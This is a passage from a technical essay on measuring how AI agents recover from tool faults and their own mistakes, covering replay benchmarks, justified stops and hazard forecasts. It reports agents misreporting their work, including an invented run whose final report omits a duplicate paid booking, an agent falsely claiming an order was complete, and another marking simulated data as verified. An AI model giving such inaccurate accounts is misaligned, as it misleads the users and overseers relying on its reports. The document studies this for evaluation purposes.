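The content of the request matters too. In Chen and colleagues' runs, agents almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of requests only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives a useful minimum standard for cases where an essential tool keeps failing and has no alternative. The agent must either report the failure and say that it can't finish the task or produce a reliable result, or clearly label the parts it couldn't verify.

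A justified stop should count as a correct response but not as a completed task. Suppose two agents each do 100 runs with one fault per run. In 90 runs the agent can repair the fault, and in ten only a person can. Agent A sometimes fails to make a repair but always stops when it should, while agent B makes every possible repair but never stops. These numbers are an illustration:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
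|---|---|---|
| Repairable faults repaired | 85 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Justified stops | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Recovery rate if stops count as recoveries | 95% | 90% |
| Runs finished with no one available to help | 85 | 90 |
| Runs finished if staff respond to requests | 95 | 90 |

Agent A is the better choice if staff are available, and agent B is better if the agent has to work alone. Counting justified stops as recoveries would make agent A look better in both cases. Reporting repairs and stops separately lets users choose the agent that suits their situation.

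Evaluators should also check that an agent stops at the right times, because any agent can reduce its wrong answers by answering less often. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped GPT-4o-mini's runs when they looked suspicious. It stopped a third of the runs, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Stopping the same number of runs at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from giving fewer answers.

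### A score sheet for three runs

The sheet below applies these rules to three invented runs of the airline task. In each run, the update tool falsely reports success at step 4. Trying the update again would work in runs 1 and 2, but the airline's system blocks every attempt in run 3.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the agent have noticed before acting? | Yes, by reading the reservation | Yes, by reading the reservation | Yes, by reading the reservation |
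| First saw the old flight | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 5 |
| First used the affected fact | Step 6: repeats the update | Step 5: tells the user the flight is changed | Step 6: repeats the update |
| Noticed before acting? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What it did next | Checks that the change is saved | Buys a new ticket and keeps the old one | Checks, finds the old flight again and asks staff for help |
| Final state | One booking, on the new flight | Two bookings, both paid for | One booking, on the old flight |
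| Harm from the repair | None | An extra ticket | None |
| Final report | Accurate | Leaves out the second booking | Accurate |
| Was stopping justified? | Did not stop early | Did not stop early | Yes, after two failed attempts |
| Result | Repaired | Noticed late, harmful repair | Justified stop, task unfinished |

The recovery rate for these three runs depends on what counts as recovery. It is 100% if the agent only has to discover the fault eventually, 67% if the user has to end up with a seat on the new flight, and 33% if the run has to end in the same state as a clean run, which only run 1 did.

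Run 2 also shows why harm to the user needs its own row. If the task requires exactly one booking, the run would have failed with or without the new ticket, so Xiao and colleagues' method would record neither a rescue nor a harm, even though the user would have paid for an extra flight.

For a forecast, runs 1 and 2 belong in the estimate for faults the agent can repair, where it made one clean repair in two attempts. Run 3 belongs in a separate estimate for faults that only a person can fix. Whether such a run succeeds depends on how quickly someone answers the agent's request.

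## Testing recovery from errors the agent made earlier

The blocked flight change began with false information from a tool, but agents also make mistakes when every tool works. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which EvoCUA-32B, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, had to order trophies for ten award categories listed in a document. The agent counted nine categories, set the quantity to nine and placed the order.

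To test recovery from mistakes an agent actually made, an evaluator can replay the actions of a recorded failed run to a point after the first mistake, then let an agent continue from there without warning it about the mistake. The number of steps between the mistake and the handover is called the takeover depth.

The mistakes are realistic because agents made them and then built on them. But the evaluator can't control which errors occur or where, and has to work out afterwards what went wrong in each run.

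### Why natural errors may be harder to catch

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared injected and natural errors. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4-by-4 Sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained injected errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. Each model then continued unfinished solutions. Some ended in an injected error, and others in an error made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

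On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognized 83% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones. The injected errors looked realistic. For multiplication, 10,000 samples from the error generator included exact copies of at least 95% of the natural errors. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to context, since a model's natural errors depend on the problem it is solving. These were tiny models trained to spot injected errors, so the gap may be smaller for agents without that training.

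Recovery may also depend on who made the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct if they came from someone else. On one set of maths problems, models produced nearly three times as many words that signal a correction, such as "but" and "however", when the error came from outside as when it was their own. An agent that takes over another agent's failed run may therefore doubt the mistake more readily than the agent that made it.

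### How CUA-Recovery replays a failed run

Hu and colleagues started from MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a calendar and a food-delivery service. They joined tasks so that each used the result of the one before, which meant an early mistake could affect later tasks. Software then carried out each combined task correctly and stored the right value at every step.

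Six agents attempted the tasks. Hu and colleagues compared each failed run with the stored values to find its root cause, which they defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes before that point so that each history contained exactly one root cause. Software replayed the run to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause and kept the case only if the replay reproduced the recorded state. Human annotators then checked the labels and the replayed states.

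The 619 failed runs yielded 2,250 erroneous states. In the main test, each agent took over its own failed runs. It received the task and its history, with the latest 20 screenshots, and could take up to 100 more steps.

Planning and perception errors, such as looking up the wrong year or miscounting trophies, made up 57.3% of root causes. Execution errors, such as typing into the wrong field, made up 19.1%. The rest were runs that stopped too early or ran out of steps. Hu and colleagues estimated from a sample of 100 runs that 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, an older training set with injected errors, were execution errors.

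The exact split depends on how annotators classify errors. The perception group includes "ineffective actions" (12.6% of all root causes), such as clicking the same button more than sixty times without placing an order. Counting these as execution errors would reduce the combined share of planning and perception to 44.7% and raise execution to 31.7%. The split also may not describe stronger agents well, because the three weakest agents supplied 83% of the 2,250 states.

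The median error also became visible only 17 steps after it occurred, and 60% of errors surfaced only at the final step. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order but failed to open the order history at step 3. It carried on, and the problem became clear only at step 43, when it falsely reported that the order was complete. A test that injects an error message does not reproduce this delay.

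### How often agents noticed and recovered

Hu and colleagues measured awareness with an AI judge, which read the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover and decided whether they acknowledged a problem in the earlier work. They define full recovery as completing the whole task in at least one of three tries. The table gives awareness first and full recovery second, both as percentages:

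| Steps after the mistake | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 24.7 / 6.4 |
| 5 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 28.3 / 6.1 |
| 10 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 30.3 / 4.4 |
| 15 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 30.4 / 3.7 |
| 20 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 32.7 / 4.6 |
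| 25 | 21.0 / 18.9 | 27.3 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 9.1 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

Awareness never exceeded 44.0%, and full recovery never exceeded 25.5%. The other two agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, almost never recovered. Agents still often completed much of the task. GPT 5.5 met 55% to 69% of the requirements, weighted by importance.

Awareness sometimes rose with depth while recovery fell. When depth increased from 20 to 25 steps, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, and its recovery rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effects of an error become easier to see as it spreads, but its cause becomes harder to find. At 25 steps, the screenshot of the mistake is no longer among the 20 that the agent can see.

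The data can't confirm this explanation. Only 69 of the states came from GPT 5.5, about a dozen per depth, and 139 came from Claude Opus 4.8, whose fall from 7.7% to zero could come from a single case. The mix of errors also changes with depth. Hu and colleagues left out any takeover point that came after the error had become visible, so the number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, and the deeper states contain only the errors that stayed hidden longest.

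Noticing an error made little difference. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs passed when the agent noticed the problem and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often recognized that something was wrong but left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. The true benefit of noticing may be larger, because an agent that first noticed on its fourth piece of reasoning would count as unaware, and an agent could count as aware without having found the actual error.

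These pass rates also conflict with the recovery rates in the table. One agent passed 34.7% of the runs in which it noticed the error and 31.1% of the others, so it should have succeeded at least once in three tries in more than 31% of cases. But no agent's recovery rate exceeded 25.5% at any depth. An appendix to *CUA-Recovery* refers to completing cases in all three runs. If the recovery rate counts only those cases, the numbers would be compatible, and the share of cases in which an agent can recover at least once would be higher than 25.5%.

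### Why replayed failures understate recovery

Even with the definition settled, these rates couldn't be used in the three-state forecast as R, the chance that an agent eventually repairs an error. Every case comes from a failed run, and the root cause is by definition a mistake that the agent never undid, so the cases leave out mistakes that agents repaired on their own.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and repairs 80 of them, while the other 20 ruin their runs. An evaluator replays those 20, and the agent recovers from five. The measured recovery rate is 25%, although R is 80%. Using 25% in the forecast would make the estimated hazard nearly four times its true value.

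*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents at the command line, avoids this bias by looking for serious errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. It also counts how many steps the agent took to get back on course. Evaluators could build replay tests the same way, by cutting runs at the first mistake whether or not the agent later succeeded.

As with injected errors, the evaluator also needs to compare the results with matched runs without the mistake. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, made this comparison on phone tasks. They restarted agents at two points in the same recorded run, just before its first mistake and just after it. These are the success rates of three models on 312 cases, whose mistakes came from 21 different models:

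| Model | From the beginning | Just before the mistake | Just after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.8% | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |

GUI-Owl-7B failed 73% of the time when it took over after the mistake, but it also failed about 60% of the time when it took over before the mistake. The last column alone therefore overstates how often it fails to recover. The mistake lowered its success rate by 13 points, or about a third of the runs it would otherwise have completed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loss was about 6% of the runs it would otherwise have completed. Across all the models tested, a mistake lowered the success rate by about seven points on average.

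The comparison is useful, but these errors were probably milder than those in *CUA-Recovery*. Lim and colleagues included only errors that an agent could still repair, and in more than two-thirds of the cases the mistake came after six steps or fewer. An AI model identified the mistakes, and on cases that people had labelled, about 91% of the steps it marked as mistakes were marked correctly.

### A damaged environment and a misleading history

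GUI-Owl-7B scored 16 points lower when it took over a correct run than when it started from the beginning. An agent that takes over has to understand work it didn't do, and if that work includes a mistake, it may also have to deal with damaged files and a misleading record of how they were damaged.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early attempt to separate these problems. Letta, which develops memory and context management for agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over where those runs had ended. The models had solved 26.3% of the original tasks on average, but solved 11.2% after taking over. The workshop paper *Recovery-Bench* reports that their ranking also changed.

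Part of that fall comes from the choice of tasks, because the takeover test uses only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, which are probably harder than average. If GPT-4o mini had solved 5% of the tasks, for example, and the stronger models had solved all of those too, their average on the remaining tasks would have been about 22% even from a clean start.

Letta then varied what the new model received. Some models saw only the environment left by the failed run. Others also received either a summary or a full list of the earlier actions. The damaged environment alone lowered success considerably. Adding the summary lowered it further, and adding the full list lowered it the most. All three versions used failed runs from the same source, so task difficulty can't explain why the results differed in this order.

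*ContinuityBench* shows that interrupting an agent can lower its success even when nobody selects or injects an error. It interrupts ordinary runs on three benchmarks, then has an agent resume the half-finished task in the same environment. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the interruption reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. If a takeover test has no interrupted clean run for comparison, researchers could mistake this drop for poor error recovery.

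A structured summary gave better results than the same summary with the full action history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence on its own, because a result at least this favourable to the summary would occur about one time in four if the two were equally good. The format of the handover does seem to matter, though. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* that, across 1,039 tasks, structured notes helped all six models find relevant evidence in a code repository and helped most of them continue the work.

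For a realistic forecast, the evaluator should prepare the history exactly as the harness would at that point, including any shortening. A full transcript could make recovery look harder than it will be, and a summary written by someone who knows about the mistake could make it look easier.

### Returning to an earlier state

A harness can sometimes avoid the misleading history by returning the agent to a saved state. If there is no saved state, the agent has to undo its own actions. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with a method called action replay.

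Bang and colleagues started with runs that an agent had completed successfully, and replayed the recorded actions several times to check that the task succeeded each time. They then chose a point in each run as the target and let a model drive the computer off course from there. The agent had up to ten steps to return to the target, after which software carried out the remaining actions from the original run. They counted a recovery as successful if the screen had matched the target and those actions still completed the task. The second condition matters because a screen can look right while a hidden setting is wrong.

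Agents rarely returned to the earlier state unless told to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-weight agent tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit instructions to restore a particular state raised the agents' success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents have this ability but ordinary task prompts don't elicit it.

The low rate without instructions doesn't show that agents fail to recover in the usual sense. An agent that applies the wrong font can choose the right one without undoing the mistake. This would complete the task but could fail the action-replay test, because the agent never restored the earlier state. Action replay best suits cases where the agent must put things back exactly, such as after changing another person's settings.

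The ability to go back also did little to improve success on ordinary tasks. With an explicit recovery step, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is the average of only two sets of runs, so both changes could be due to chance. When an agent failed to restore the right state, it sometimes continued as if it had succeeded. In one run, the agent tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open.

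Lim and colleagues' data suggest that the best remedy depends on when the mistake happened. Starting just before the mistake rather than just after it raised success by 8.8 points if the mistake came within the first few steps, but by only 3.4 points if it came after seven or more steps. Giving the agent one correct action after the mistake did not help with early mistakes and raised success by 5.9 points for late ones. But they measured this second remedy against runs in which the next action was wrong, so the result probably overstates how much it would help an agent that would otherwise choose its own next action.

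### Evidence that agents overlook

Returning an agent to an earlier state helps only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that restoring the agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

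Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those runs (88%), an agent had this information but didn't act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of the 60, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, an agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

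Someone or something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the agent's new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief, and the same problem came back in another form. Similarly, agents in some *CUA-Recovery* runs noticed a problem but left its consequences in place.

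Because the sample contains only failed runs, the 88% doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. Claude, the language model that annotated the runs, also had information that they had failed, and a contradiction is easier to see in hindsight. Wang and colleagues had no human annotations of the evidence to compare with Claude's.

The researchers could check only where the errors began. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those, the step Claude identified as the start of the error was within one step of that mistake. Some difference is expected, because an error can begin before the step that makes failure unavoidable.

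Language models can also flag faults in runs that have none. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that the newest AI judges it tested marked a failure point in eight of ten successful runs. In failed runs, judges tended to place the failure too late or miss it entirely. An evaluator relying on these labels could start a replay before the real mistake, or long after it, and get a misleading recovery rate. People could check a sample of the labels, including some from successful runs, to estimate how large this problem is.

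### When to use injected faults, replayed errors or both

Injected faults are better for testing how an agent responds to failures outside its control. An injected timeout looks the same to the agent as one from a real service. Evaluators can also repeat an injected fault hundreds of times, give every agent the same one, and test faults that are too rare or too harmful to wait for.

Injection also allows a stricter test of diagnosis, because the evaluator already knows what caused the failure. With a natural error, the evaluator would first have to establish the cause by hand. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) injected faults into 83 data-processing environments and asked agents to find the source of a wrong result. Seven commercial models named the right cause 48% of the time on average. In about 18% of those correct answers, the model had inspected less than half of the evidence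 linking the cause to the result, so it may have guessed.

Replayed errors are better for testing whether an agent can recognize mistakes in its own work, because nobody knows in advance which document an agent will misread or which wrong assumption it will build into a plan. But replay requires an environment that behaves the same way each time, which rules out most live services. Replay also becomes harder as agents improve, because they produce fewer failures to replay.

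GPT 5.5 supplied 69 states, compared with 683 from OpenCUA-72B. Even if GPT 5.5 had recovered from all 69, and the cases were independent, an evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it leaves less than about 4% of such errors unrepaired. The earlier example of a 1,000-step task required a rate of at most 0.74%. The cases also aren't independent, because one failed run can supply up to six states.

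Replay is fairly cheap once the cases exist, since repeating recorded actions requires no model calls. Hu and colleagues estimate that each continuation by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.41 and took about 70 minutes. Finding and checking the errors takes more work. The study's ten annotators had to read whole runs.

A forecast for a long run needs both kinds of test if tools can fail and the agent can also make mistakes. Suppose tools fail on 2% of steps and the agent repairs 99% of the resulting errors. It also makes its own mistakes on 0.5% of steps and repairs 80% of those. These numbers are an illustration:

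| Source of the error | Errors per step | Share left unrepaired | Contribution to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.020 | 1% | 0.0002 |
| The agent | 0.005 | 20% | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.025 | | 0.0012 |

In this example, about 30% of runs would complete 1,000 steps. An evaluator who tested only tool faults and assumed the agent also repaired 99% of its own mistakes would forecast 78%. The agent's mistakes are only a fifth of all errors, but they cause most of the failures.

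Evaluators can also combine the two methods in a single test. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) contains 10,626 cases, made up of real runs with errors and correct runs with injected errors. The real runs show which mistakes agents make, and the injected errors provide enough examples of each of 14 types. The harder cases are flawed runs with further errors injected, or real runs in which an error had spread. GPT-4o mini's average score for diagnosing the problem fell from 46 out of 100 on the easier cases to 40 on the harder ones, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 79 to 76.

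The same approach could test an agent on tool failures that occur while it still holds a false belief. An evaluator could replay a run to five steps after the agent's mistake, then make the next tool call time out. The evaluator could compare this run with three matched runs (one with only the mistake, one with only the timeout, and one with neither) to see what each problem contributes.

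## Checking whether recovery weakens as a run grows longer

The three-state forecast uses one repair rate for the whole run, which is valid only if an agent is as likely to fix an error at step 900 as at step 9. Short tests measure recovery only near the start of a run. If recovery weakens later, a forecast based on them will overestimate the chance of success.

### Recovery on larger tasks

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery on tasks of very different sizes. Its benchmark has 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including a logistics company and a factory. Larger tasks contain more pieces of work, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. A rule-based program first completed every task, which showed that they were all possible. A task's size is the number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their results. Tasks in the smallest group have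 up to 64,000 tokens, and those in the largest have between 512,000 and 1 million.

Five models, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every task once. Each task consists of many smaller goals, and the environment notifies the agent when its work on a goal fails a check. Liu and colleagues counted the agent as recovering if the same goal passed within the next seven checks. On average, agents recovered from 87.9% of failures in the smallest tasks and 73.0% in the largest. The rate fell for every model, by 8.4 percentage points for Grok 4.6 and 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

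A fall of that size matters a great deal when a run contains several errors. If an agent has to repair five independent errors to succeed, its chance of success is

0.879^5 ≈ 52%

at the first rate, and

0.730^5 ≈ 21%

at the second. An evaluator who measured recovery on the smallest tasks would therefore overestimate success on the largest by a factor of two and a half.

Larger tasks also contain more errors. Runs with at least one failed goal averaged about three failed goals in the smallest tasks and 20 in the largest. Twenty independent errors would leave a success rate of only 0.2%, but agents completed 27% of the largest tasks in nearly the same set of runs, so the errors can't have been both independent and evenly spread across runs. Some runs probably had far fewer than 20 errors, and some repairs probably fixed several failures at once.

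Most of the fall came from agents that stopped working on a failed goal, as the appendix to *SkillHorizon* shows:

| What happened to failed goals | Smallest tasks | Largest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed within seven further checks | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Never passed, fewer than seven checks | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Failed all seven checks | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Agents rarely tried seven times and failed, even in the largest tasks. They more often moved on, ended the run or ran out of tool calls. Their ability to repair an error may therefore have declined less than the recovery rate did.

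Many agents also gave up on the whole task early. Liu and colleagues counted runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed, having met less than a quarter of its goals and with more than half of its tool calls left. These early stops made up 2.4% of failed submissions in the smallest tasks and 54.0% in the largest. As a share of all runs, they rose from 0.5% to 36.3%.

A short recovery test would probably miss an agent's tendency to abandon unfinished work, because it leaves the agent little to abandon. This problem may also need a different remedy from poor error repair. For example, a harness could reject a final answer while goals remain open, but that wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know how to fix its errors.

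*SkillHorizon* doesn't settle whether recovery weakens during a run. The agents made the errors themselves, and the larger tasks were different tasks with more dependencies, so errors in them may have been harder to repair. The mix of businesses in which errors occurred also changed with task size. Liu and colleagues averaged recovery over whole runs, so an agent's recovery rate on a large task could have been as low at the start as at the end.

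### Mistakes in the agent's own history

One possible reason for weaker recovery is that a longer history contains more of the agent's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether seeing its own mistakes leads a model to make more.

The models received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven models in the first experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

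Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect under this condition, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

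Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. Self-conditioning may partly explain why a wrong step was so much more common after another wrong step in Rahman and colleagues' software runs.

Earlier errors had little effect on reasoning models, also called thinking models. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues propose two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train these models to get the right answer rather than to continue the text, and they may approach each turn afresh because the history leaves out their earlier reasoning. Earlier errors still lowered the accuracy of other models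 when they were prompted to write out their reasoning.

Most of today's strongest agents are thinking models, so they may be much less vulnerable, though adding numbers is an easy task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at harder reasoning problems into the context of 11 models. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new solutions tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checks eliminated the effect.

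Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that the error rate q rises after an error. Its most important limitation for forecasting is that it doesn't test the repair rate r. An agent that made more mistakes after the first one could still be just as good at fixing each of them.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that it resembled about 20% of failures in GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% in an online-shopping benchmark and 48% in simulated household tasks. These estimates rest on judgements made by hand, and an agent that repeats a mistake may instead be stuck on a difficult task.

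Newer studies of longer runs also find falling accuracy, but they disagree about the cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on tasks such as updating account balances and following a chain of links. Accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. Part of this fall may come from earlier mistakes carrying forward, because a balance that is wrong once usually stays wrong. The paper's projections are also hard to interpret, because they give 42% success over eight steps from an average step accuracy of 0.61, although eight independent steps at that accuracy would all succeed only 2% of the time.

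*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three things a model must do in a long run: recognize a record it has already seen, process the current one, and keep a count. Errors in recognizing duplicates became more common as runs grew longer, while the count stayed correct and processing held steady. The model was no worse in longer runs at recognizing a record seen a given number of steps earlier, but it had to remember records from further back. It also mistook more new records for old ones. Recovery could follow the same pattern, in which case agents might keep fixing visible errors but miss those that contradict something from hundreds of steps ago.

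The number of dependent steps may matter more than the amount of text. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark in which agents restore missing parts of web applications, nine models did worse when a task required more repairs that depended on one another. Performance declined even after the context had nearly stopped growing, and among runs with similar context lengths.

Some evidence suggests that recovery can improve during a run. Duan and colleagues looked at cases where an agent repaired one error and later faced another in the same run. It repaired 76.0% of the later errors if they were of the same type as the earlier one, but only 47.5% if they were of a different type. Repairs of the same type also tended to take no longer the second time. The agent may have learned from the earlier repair, which was still in its history. But the difference could also appear without any learning, because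 some types of error are easier than others, and an agent that can fix one easy error can usually fix the next.

### When trimming the history helps

If old mistakes in the history cause new ones, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by showing the model only its most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. This works when the task is to keep a running total, because the model needs only the latest value.

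Mittal found the opposite. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by about 0.50 with a shortened one. This may be because a model with the full history could recalculate a balance from the original instructions, while a model with the shortened history had to rely on the latest balance, even if it was wrong.

*SkillHorizon*'s agents could look up missing information, and trimming did less lasting damage. When the harness had removed an earlier result that the agent needed, 77.2% of its work passed the first check, compared with 84.5% when the result remained in its context. Retries narrowed the gap to about two percentage points, but agents needed twice as many extra checks on average after trimming. Trimming could therefore matter more when an agent has few tool calls left.

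Removing a mistake from an agent's history doesn't remove it from the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the history no longer matches the environment. In one experiment, agents filled in a plan, such as a weekly schedule of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each space. The researchers saved 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, each about two-thirds of the way through the task.

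GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each saved state with different versions of the history, while the plan still contained the wrong value. Pakhomov and colleagues defined recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong spaces that held the right value at the end:

| Version of the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
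| Original plus a note containing no useful information | 51% |
| Original plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |

Both the rewritten history and the helpful note contained the right answer. The note improved recovery by 15 points over an uninformative note of the same length, but the rewritten history reduced it by 6 points, perhaps because it made the work look finished. About 71% of the continuations used all 24 allowed steps, so agents given the rewritten history might have caught up with more steps.

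A second experiment varied both the history and the environment. After agents changed some data in simulated phone and web apps, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or undid it. When the change was missing, the same two models completed 45% of tasks if the history reported a failure and 28% if it reported a success. When the change was present, a success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. A harness that shortens the history should therefore check its summary against the environment.

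Removing the text of a failed action may still be useful for small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and that the call's text accounts for 83% of this effect. It recommends keeping the explanation of the error and removing the call. That advice may not suit larger models, because Llama 3.3 70B handled unfixable errors much worse when Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with a note.

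How a harness handles the agent's history can change the result a lot, so evaluators should test late recovery in the harness the agent will use on the long task, with the same rules for shortening the history.

### What success rates at different lengths can show

If agents make errors at a constant rate but recover from them less often as a run continues, their hazard should rise. METR's data on tasks of many lengths might therefore show whether recovery weakens, without a new experiment.

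Ord used these data first to propose a constant hazard, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and later a declining one, based on Hamilton's Weibull curves. On a Weibull curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord estimates k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

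The choice of k greatly affects forecasts. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed on 6% of 40-hour tasks if k were 1, and on 20% if k were 0.6. On one-hour tasks, it would succeed 93% of the time with a k of 1, and 84% with a k of 0.6. Estimates for very high success rates are even less certain. Ord notes that a Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but that the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve.

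None of this shows how the hazard changes within a task. Take the earlier example of equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with constant hazards of 0.001 and 0.01 per step:

| Steps | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Average hazard among surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.0036 |
| 200 | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.0023 |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 31% | 0.0011 |
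| 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | 18% | 0.0010 |

A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at 100 and 1,000 steps has a k of 0.57, close to the value Ord gives for AI agents, even though no task in the example has a falling hazard.

Zhao proves that such a curve gives only a lower limit on the k within each task, assuming that every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape and that tasks differ only in how large the hazard is. If a curve fitted to all the tasks has a k of 0.6, the k within each task could be any value from 0.6 upwards, including values above 1.

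Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. In the example, an agent that attempts each 100-step task twice succeeds both times on 82% of easy tasks and 14% of hard ones, or 48% overall. This equals its success rate on single runs of 200 steps, as it must when the hazard within each task is constant. Now suppose the agent failed only at obstacles that stopped it at the same step in every run. The hazard would be zero before the obstacle and very high at it, and the agent would succeed in both runs whenever it succeeded in one, or 64% of the time. Therefore, if runs agree more often than they would under a constant hazard, that is evidence that the hazard rises, and if they agree less often, that is evidence that it falls.

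Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which all the runs by one agent on one task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older release, the evidence for a rising hazard held for each of the five strongest models even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times.

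The newer release gave less consistent results. Across all tasks, nine of the ten strongest models showed evidence of a rising hazard. Only five models had enough data to compare runs launched at different times, and three of those five showed such evidence. None of the ten showed it when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured the human time rather than estimated it.

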